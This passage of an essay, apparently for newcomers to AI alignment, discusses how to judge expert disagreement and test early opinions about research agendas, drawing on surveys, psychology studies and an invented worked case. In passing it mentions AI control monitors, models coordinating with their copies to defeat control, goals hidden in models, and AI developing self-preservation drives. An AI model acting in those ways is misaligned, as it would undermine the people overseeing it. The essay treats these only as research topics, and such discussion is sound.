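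Discussing the proposals did not by itself bring researchers closer to colleagues who had not taken part. After discussion, they agreed with those colleagues on 49% of all judgements. Agreement was 68% when a researcher was still strongly confident, compared with 42% for medium confidence and 46% for weak confidence. Before discussion, judgements made with strong confidence had 59% agreement. An expert's confidence may therefore be more informative after a colleague has had a chance to challenge it, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

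Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. The most common, at 23%, was that researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21% of cases, they weighed a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty differently. Both resemble disagreements about whether an agenda will work and whether it deserves effort, and both are hard to settle by reading more. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work.

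A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post about the benchmark objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. This matches the paper, which reports 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The researchers also sometimes judged work outside their own area. With more time, and on proposals closer to their expertise, they might well agree more. But all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may have had more in common than alignment researchers in general.

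AI models were not a good substitute for the researchers' judgement. Baig and colleagues tested several in August 2026, and the best, Claude Fable 5, matched the confident researcher's preference in 60% of the pairs. None of the others did clearly better than chance.

Agreement also depends on who counts as an expert. Severin Field's survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that its users can turn off. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation. Average agreement with four of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), differed between professions:

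| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

A newcomer who asks experts whether AI is dangerous could get quite different answers from a safety researcher and a professor of machine learning, although most people in every group thought researchers should be concerned about the risks.

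Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the alignment literature. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who weren't. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about alignment, so the worry may come before the reading. Field also had participants read a short passage, which for most of them was about the dangers of advanced technology, and found no significant change in their views. That counts slightly against the idea that sceptics only lack information, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

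The survey can't show how far alignment researchers agree with each other. At most ten of the participants worked on AI safety, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied. The statements were about risk, not research agendas. Some answers may also be out of date, because AI has advanced a great deal since Field published the survey in February 2025.

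### Scientists' own illusions

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil say that experts in older and better-tested fields also think they understand more than they do. Their essay lists nine overlapping illusions of understanding. One is knowing that you don't fully understand something but assuming that the best experts do. Another is assuming that whoever is explaining something understands it well and has explained it correctly and completely. Newcomers are prone to both. Someone who can't say why training should produce an honest debater may wrongly think that a researcher could.

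The essay's main example is linear regression, which means fitting a straight line to data. Most scientists use it and believe they understand it. Yet trends in combined data can mislead them, as in these figures for the average number of children per family in Canada in the 1970s:

| Language spoken at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
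| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families were larger than English-speaking ones both in Quebec and elsewhere, but smaller in the country as a whole. This is because 85.3% of French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families were smaller, compared with only 6.1% of English-speaking families. The French average is therefore .853 × 1.80 + .147 × 2.14 = 1.85, and the English one is .061 × 1.64 + .939 × 1.97 = 1.95. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it could easily affect alignment experiments. One monitor might catch a larger share of both easy and hard attacks than another, yet have a lower overall score because its developers tested it mostly on hard ones.

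Experts agree on how to explain Simpson's paradox, but they still disagree about a puzzle that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. In his imaginary school, neither the boys' average weight nor the girls' changes between the start and end of the year. One statistician concludes that nothing has affected the boys and girls differently. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight, finds that the boys ended up heavier, and concludes that boys gained more.

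Lord thought the second conclusion absurd. If a girl and a boy weigh the same, she is likely to be heavy for a girl and he is likely to be light for a boy, so regression to the mean predicts that she will lose weight and he will gain it. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil agree with Lord, but respected statisticians have defended the second conclusion ever since, partly because they think the causal question is ambiguous. Everyone in this dispute has the same data and can do the arithmetic. Alignment researchers can likewise disagree about what an experiment shows without any of them having missed something a newcomer could look up.

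Still, Shiffrin and his co-authors think people generally have to rely on expert consensus where one exists. They recommend checking what the consensus is based on, since several experts may be relying on a single source. A newcomer who hears three researchers praise an agenda could ask each of them which result persuaded them. If all three name the same paper, the newcomer has one piece of evidence. The essay is an argument from examples and contains no new data on how often scientists overrate their understanding.

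In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies that every explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone shouldn't count as an illusion. He would keep the word for cases such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realise how limited its scope is. This is partly a dispute about words, because the original essay also describes the illusion as overestimating one's own understanding. But Heck's narrower meaning is easier to apply. A newcomer can ask a researcher which results have counted against their agenda and when it would not help. Someone who answers both questions well could still be wrong about whether the agenda will work, but is less likely to be under an illusion in Heck's sense.

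Heck also says that scientists often disagree about which explanation is best but agree much more easily on which are almost certainly wrong. If this is true of alignment, experienced researchers should be more reliable when they say that an idea has failed than when they say which agenda is most promising. They can still be wrong about failures. Shiffrin and his co-authors mention that scientists dismissed continental drift for decades, so a newcomer should ask whether anyone has tested the rejected idea or people merely found it implausible.

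Heck recommends uncovering illusions with mathematical models that make precise predictions and with preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration serves the same purpose for researchers as a written list of predictions does for a newcomer. If an alignment researcher has preregistered an experiment, a newcomer can compare the predictions with the results. That comparison is better evidence of the researcher's judgement than how confident the researcher sounds.

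## Deciding what to do with an early opinion

A newcomer who has checked an opinion and asked a few researchers about it can drop it, hold it as a hypothesis, defer to someone better placed to judge it, or act on it for a limited purpose such as choosing a first project. They can also combine these choices. Someone might suspect that debate will fail, admit that an experienced researcher who disagrees is more likely to be right, and still choose a first project on something else.

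### What speaks for each choice

Dropping an opinion makes sense when the reasons for it no longer hold, for example when it rested on a slogan the newcomer couldn't turn into an explanation. But a newcomer who drops every opinion they can't prove will have nothing left to test. Holding the opinion as a hypothesis, with a probability and a note of what would change it, has little downside. The main risk is that the opinion will steer later reading.

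Newcomers have reason to defer to experienced people, who know more. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* reviews experiments in which people received advice and then learned by trial and error. According to the paper, accurate advice can improve learning considerably, but inaccurate advice often harms it because people discount results that contradict what they were told. So a newcomer has to choose advisers well, which is hard because alignment researchers often disagree.

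It is also easy to keep trusting the wrong person. In a small experiment reported in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of biased impression formation in lonely individuals*, people learned which of two advisers was honest. They corrected their impression when the dishonest adviser became honest, but kept taking the other adviser's advice after that adviser became dishonest. A newcomer may make a similar mistake with an honest researcher. Someone who gave them excellent advice about interpretability may know little about agent foundations, and the newcomer may trust them just as much on both.

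Even a newcomer who thinks an expert is probably right may do better to work on something other than what the expert recommends. Suppose the expert recommends robustness, but the newcomer doesn't fully understand how the expert thinks it would reduce the danger. The newcomer might have a 1% chance of producing anything useful on robustness, against 50% on an agenda whose reasoning they can follow. Robustness would have to be more than 50 times as valuable to be the better choice. These figures are invented, and 50% is generous for a beginner. The argument also mostly fails if the expert can mentor the newcomer and explain the missing reasoning.

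Acting on a view often takes less certainty than asserting it. Let G be how much better things go if the newcomer acts on the view and it is right, and L how much worse they go if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the view is right satisfies pG > (1 − p)L, or:

p > L / (G + L)

A newcomer who chooses the wrong two-month project still learns research skills, so the loss might be half the possible gain, in which case they need to be only about 33% sure. Telling a reading group that an agenda is worthless does little good if the opinion is right and could put several people off good work if it is wrong. If the loss is nine times the gain, the newcomer needs to be 90% sure. By the same formula, moving to another country for a five-year doctorate requires more certainty than a summer project.

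Some useful work hardly depends on how someone ranks the research agendas. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said his team's bottleneck had shifted from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things done inside a complicated organisation. A good engineer could help with that without first deciding whether interpretability matters more than debate.

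### Advice from people in the field

Alignment circles often encourage newcomers to form an inside view, and the pressure can do harm. One person who now works on interpretability felt obliged to decide, before graduating, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research directions were useful. The task seemed impossible because experienced people contradicted each other, and it nearly drove the person out of the field. After three internships and a job, the person had begun to form clearer views through the work, though with large gaps.

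That experience led to the advice that newcomers should understand several researchers' models before judging any of them. They should be able to restate a researcher's reasoning in a form the researcher accepts, and say where it differs from a rival's. The reason given is that inside views feel true whether or not they are, and many convinced people contradict each other. Forming a view without deferring to anyone is also impractical. Forecasting when very capable AI will arrive, for instance, requires knowledge of hardware, economics, finance and international politics as well as machine learning, and probably nobody is expert in all of them. On this account, a newcomer makes progress by breaking a claim they take on trust into smaller claims and investigating some of those.

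A more experienced researcher objected that understanding a view can't be cleanly separated from judging it. Someone who can predict what a colleague would say about a new case, and what evidence would change their mind, must already have some idea of how good the colleague's view is. The reply was that one can see how a conclusion follows from an assumption without knowing why anyone believes the assumption. The researcher answered that the assumption is then the part one hasn't understood.

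This dispute is partly about words, and both sides would probably want a newcomer who can't explain a step to say so. The objector also thinks inside views matter mainly for research, which requires many small decisions that a conclusion taken on trust can't guide, and less for someone who only needs correct beliefs.

People also disagree about how to form such views. The interpretability researcher recommends trying things and talking to people, and advises against months of solitary thought. The objector formed much of their view by reading and thinking for months, and points out that nobody can run experiments on systems that don't exist yet.

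A 2026 post is harsher about how well people in the field understand their own opinions. It is based on conversations with roughly 75 fellows on research programmes, mostly in AI governance. Its writer suspects that a large share of them couldn't explain from scratch how AI might cause a catastrophe, and thinks anyone who isn't deeply confused about AI risk has probably not examined their assumptions. The programmes last only eight to 12 weeks, mentors want progress on their own agendas, and future employers want to see a paper. Confused fellows may also keep quiet for fear of looking as if they don't belong.

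These are impressions from informal chats, and the writer didn't test anyone. The explanation is plausible, though, and it takes little effort to try the proposed remedy of writing out the argument for AI risk from memory, as one would explain an agenda. But confusion alone isn't a sign of insight, since a reader may just have skipped the relevant page.

### A newcomer who trusted herself too little

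In 2022 a data scientist described spending several years failing to form an opinion about AI safety. She had a master's degree in machine learning and about five years' experience in industry, yet she told herself that she knew too little or wasn't talented enough to work on it. She eventually read two well-known books and took an introductory course, but still had no coherent view.

By some measures she had learned a lot. She could explain why an intelligent system wouldn't pick up human values simply by being good at something else, a question she hadn't felt able to judge before. She had also noticed that the course described a model as "deceiving" its developers when human raters had misjudged what they saw. The course's designer agreed the wording was ambiguous and rewrote the passage. He suspected she remained unconvinced largely because she was applying unusually high standards.

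Her account also shows that underconfidence can affect other people. Some acquaintances took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and seemed unconvinced. Meanwhile, she was telling herself that she wasn't qualified to have an opinion. The obstacle was partly social, because she feared losing friends or having to leave a movement she liked if she decided that its members were wrong.

Low expectations can also sustain themselves. In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs and Their Revision*, people received feedback on how well they could estimate quantities and tended to revise their beliefs about their ability in ways that confirmed what they already expected. A newcomer who expects to be bad at alignment may remember the one question they got wrong. Quiz scores and written predictions can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence.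 Someone who answers nine out of ten questions correctly but says they understood nothing should raise their estimate of how much they understood.

### Whether early opinions help people learn

Waiting to take a side until one has read enough may be harder than it sounds. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies, with more than 2,000 people, in which participants expected themselves and others to weigh more evidence before reaching a conclusion than they actually did. They began to take a stance from the first piece of evidence. Many newcomers will therefore have an opinion by the second week whether they want one or not, and their choice is whether to make it explicit.

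In *Learning By Writing*, Holden Karnofsky argues for writing down an opinion very early. He reads one to three prominent pieces on each side of a question, then boldly states what he calls an "incredibly premature hypothesis". He lists its weaknesses, reads whatever seems most likely to change his mind, and rewrites it, often arguing the opposite side for a while. When he investigated whether life had steadily improved throughout history, he first wrote that it had. He then noticed that all his charts came from books that might be biased, so he tried arguing that hunter-gatherers had lived better in some important ways. He now thinks both versions were wrong.

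Writing down an early opinion helps a reader choose what to study next. Karnofsky could have studied dozens of charts about the past few centuries, but by writing down his claim he saw that its weakest point was much earlier in history. Similarly, a newcomer who writes "AI control will fail because models will coordinate with their copies" knows to read about whether models would do that. But Karnofsky is a practised investigator reporting on himself. He finds the process exhausting, and about half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts or conventional wisdom anyway.

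Some experimental evidence supports starting with a theory, even a wrong one. In *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance Through Primary and Secondary Sources of Evidence*, most of the 102 children already had a theory about how objects balance. Children who saw or heard about evidence against their theories were more likely than a control group to move to a better one, particularly if they already had a theory. However, the children without a theory may simply have been less advanced, and balancing objects gives much clearer feedback than alignment does.

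A theory helps people only if they work out what it predicts. A comment on *The Valley of Bad Theory* gives the example of a wheel with movable weights. People who know some physics may assume that only the wheel's moment of inertia affects how fast it goes, and forget that moving the weights can also change its starting energy. They would notice the mistake if they calculated the speeds and compared them with the real ones, but not if they relied on a general feeling that the theory fits.

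Newcomers' opinions may also be useful to others. Newcomers make some different mistakes from insiders, so they sometimes notice what insiders miss, as the data scientist did. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* found that simulated groups could make better decisions when their members were somewhat reluctant to give up their views. Because those members were simple programs, the result only slightly supports letting some newcomers be stubborn.

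However, some evidence suggests that early ideas can stop people from seeing things. In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people a blurred picture that slowly came into focus. People who started with a very blurred version were much worse at recognising it than those who started with a slightly blurred one, apparently because their early guesses got in the way. A summary of a research agenda lacks detail, like a blurred picture, so a guess based on it might interfere with reading a paper in the same way.

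*A Hypothesis is a Liability* describes a 2020 experiment in which students analysed a dataset that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students given specific questions, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, found the gorilla much less often than students asked only what they could conclude, though this may be because the questions gave them less reason to explore. A newcomer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by reading one paper with a hypothesis in mind and the next without one.

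Writing an opinion down may bias a newcomer's later judgements, as giving an evaluation did in all the experiments in *The cost of asking*. But people who don't write their guesses down tend to forget the wrong ones. It is probably still better to write a dated note with a probability, especially a private one, because the newcomer then has no audience to stay consistent for.

The first evidence people see doesn't always influence them most. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, note that early evidence dominates in some perception experiments and late evidence in others, even when the tasks look equivalent. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* reports a preregistered experiment that is closer to judging research. Both undergraduates and academics gave more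 weight to whichever result came last, although the researchers had expected them to cling to a small first study after a larger one contradicted it. The researchers recommend imagining the results in the opposite order. A newcomer who reads about a successful interpretability experiment and then a strong critique of the field could ask whether the critique would seem as damaging if they had read it first.

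### Why dismissing an agenda is riskier than liking one

Early opinions seem most likely to last when they stop people from getting further evidence. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, in which 456 people played beekeepers. Players earned one point for approaching a safe bee, lost three for approaching a dangerous one, and got nothing for avoiding a bee. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features, such as two legs and a dotted body. Someone who avoided every dotted bee would never lose points but would miss many safe bees.

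Half the conditions revealed what each bee was whatever the player did. In the others, players found out only if they approached it. Liu and colleagues also varied the order of the first 24 bees. This table gives the share of people who were using an overly simple rule in the final test:

| Order of the early bees | Told about every bee | Told only about bees they approached |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 21.3% |
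| Danger seemed to depend on one feature | 8.0% | 42.7% |
| All kinds of safe bee came before a dangerous one | 3.7% | 28.9% |

A misleading start did little harm to people who kept getting feedback, but among people who had to approach a bee to learn about it, a misleading start doubled the share who got stuck. A more balanced start was no better than a random one.

A newcomer who decides that interpretability is a dead end may stop reading about it, and then they won't find out if they were wrong. Someone who overrates it will probably go on to work on it and run into its problems, even though they may be slow to accept those problems. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* found that people learn more from outcomes that favour their own choice. Negative opinions formed from summaries therefore deserve more caution than positive ones. A newcomer can check a negative opinion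 by reading something about the dismissed agenda every month or two, preferably a recent result that its supporters are proud of.

### A worked case

Suppose a mathematics graduate, Hanna, finishes a six-week course and says, "Interpretability is a dead end and agent foundations matters more." Hanna and her results below are invented. Her sentence combines the four kinds of opinion, so she considers them one at a time.

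The day after rereading the summaries, Hanna writes keywords for each from memory. She rates her understanding of agent foundations at 6 out of 7 and of interpretability at 5. Her mentor then asks ten questions about each agenda's proposals, and she gets four right on agent foundations and eight on interpretability. Luck could explain some of the gap, but she has clearly been favouring an agenda she can't yet describe well.

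Hanna writes out her case against interpretability to check whether it holds together. She reasons that large networks are too complicated for anyone to understand completely, so nobody will be able to verify a model's goals, and therefore interpretability can't make models safe. The last step works only if incomplete understanding is useless, but a method that detected some dangerous plans might still make a good monitor for AI control.

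Her case for agent foundations is that engineers can't make a system safe until they can describe it. She gets stuck trying to explain what developers would do differently once they had the theory. The paper she reads proves results about idealised agents but leaves open how they apply to trained networks. The gap is in the research as well as her knowledge, so she lowers her rating of the agenda's promise from 6 to 4. She also suspects that she accepted the summary too easily because she likes mathematics.

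Another problem with sorting the agendas by their assumptions is that the agendas may depend on each other. Researchers need some idea of what counts as a goal before they can find one inside a network, and agent foundations might supply it. They also have to look inside real networks to find out whether a theory of goals fits them. If interpretability were a dead end, agent foundations might become less useful too.

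To test Hanna's pessimism about interpretability, her mentor copies out the methods of 12 experiments, including some that failed. Hanna gives each a 20% chance of beating a simple alternative, and eight of them do. Her Brier score is .44, much worse than the .25 she would have got by saying 50% every time. If her 20% had been right and the results were independent, the chance of eight or more successes would have been less than one in a thousand. She was too pessimistic about present methods, though they could still fail on more capable models. She finds no comparable set of results to predict for agent foundations, so her optimism about it remains untested.

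Hanna can't tell which agenda deserves more effort, because she doesn't know how many people work on either or what more of them would achieve. She asks one researcher from each. Both doubt that anyone will fully understand a large model soon, but they disagree about how much that matters. Their shared doubt is more useful to her than either one's overall verdict.

She can now fairly say something like this:

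> "I think there's an 80% chance that nobody will completely explain how one of the largest models works in the next five years, partly because two researchers with opposite preferences told me so. I don't know whether partial methods will be enough to make models safer, and I underestimated how well they work now. I can't yet explain how agent foundations would help with a real system. I have no view on which of the two deserves more effort. I'm going to spend six weeks on an agent foundations problem because I enjoy the mathematics, and I'll reconsider if I still can't explain the connection by then."

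Hanna has kept her plan while giving up most of the claim she had used to justify it.

### Telling a tested opinion from a borrowed one

A mentor who had heard only Hanna's original sentence couldn't have known whether she had worked it out or picked it up from someone at the course. A few questions would help:

| Mentor's question | Answer that suggests a borrowed opinion | Answer that suggests a tested one |
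|---|---|---|
| How did you come to think this? | "Most serious people seem to agree." | "I read a critic first, then a paper by someone on the other side." |
| What result would change your mind? | "Interpretability would have to solve alignment." | "Researchers finding a goal that another team had hidden in a model." |
| If that happened tomorrow, what else would you think differently about? | "Nothing, really." | "I'd think better of AI control, because it might get a better monitor." |
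| Which part are you taking on trust? | "None of it." | "That the methods will stop working on larger models. I can't judge that." |

The third question is probably the hardest to answer by repeating someone else's phrases, because the newcomer has to apply the opinion to a case they may not have read about. It also helps to ask them to state the opposing case in words its supporters would accept. If the only reason they can give for interpretability research is that the researchers like pretty pictures, they probably learned about it from a critic.

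Nobody has tested how well these questions work. Articulate people will do better on them than their understanding warrants, and nervous people will do worse. A mentor can make it easier to admit confusion by first naming something in their own field that they don't understand. If a newcomer freezes in conversation, the mentor can ask for written answers and give them time to think.

A newcomer can reasonably borrow an opinion if they say whose it is. If Hanna repeats her mentor's doubts about interpretability as her own, other newcomers may count them as a second, independent opinion. Mentors can help prevent this by saying which of their opinions they have tested and which they got from a colleague.
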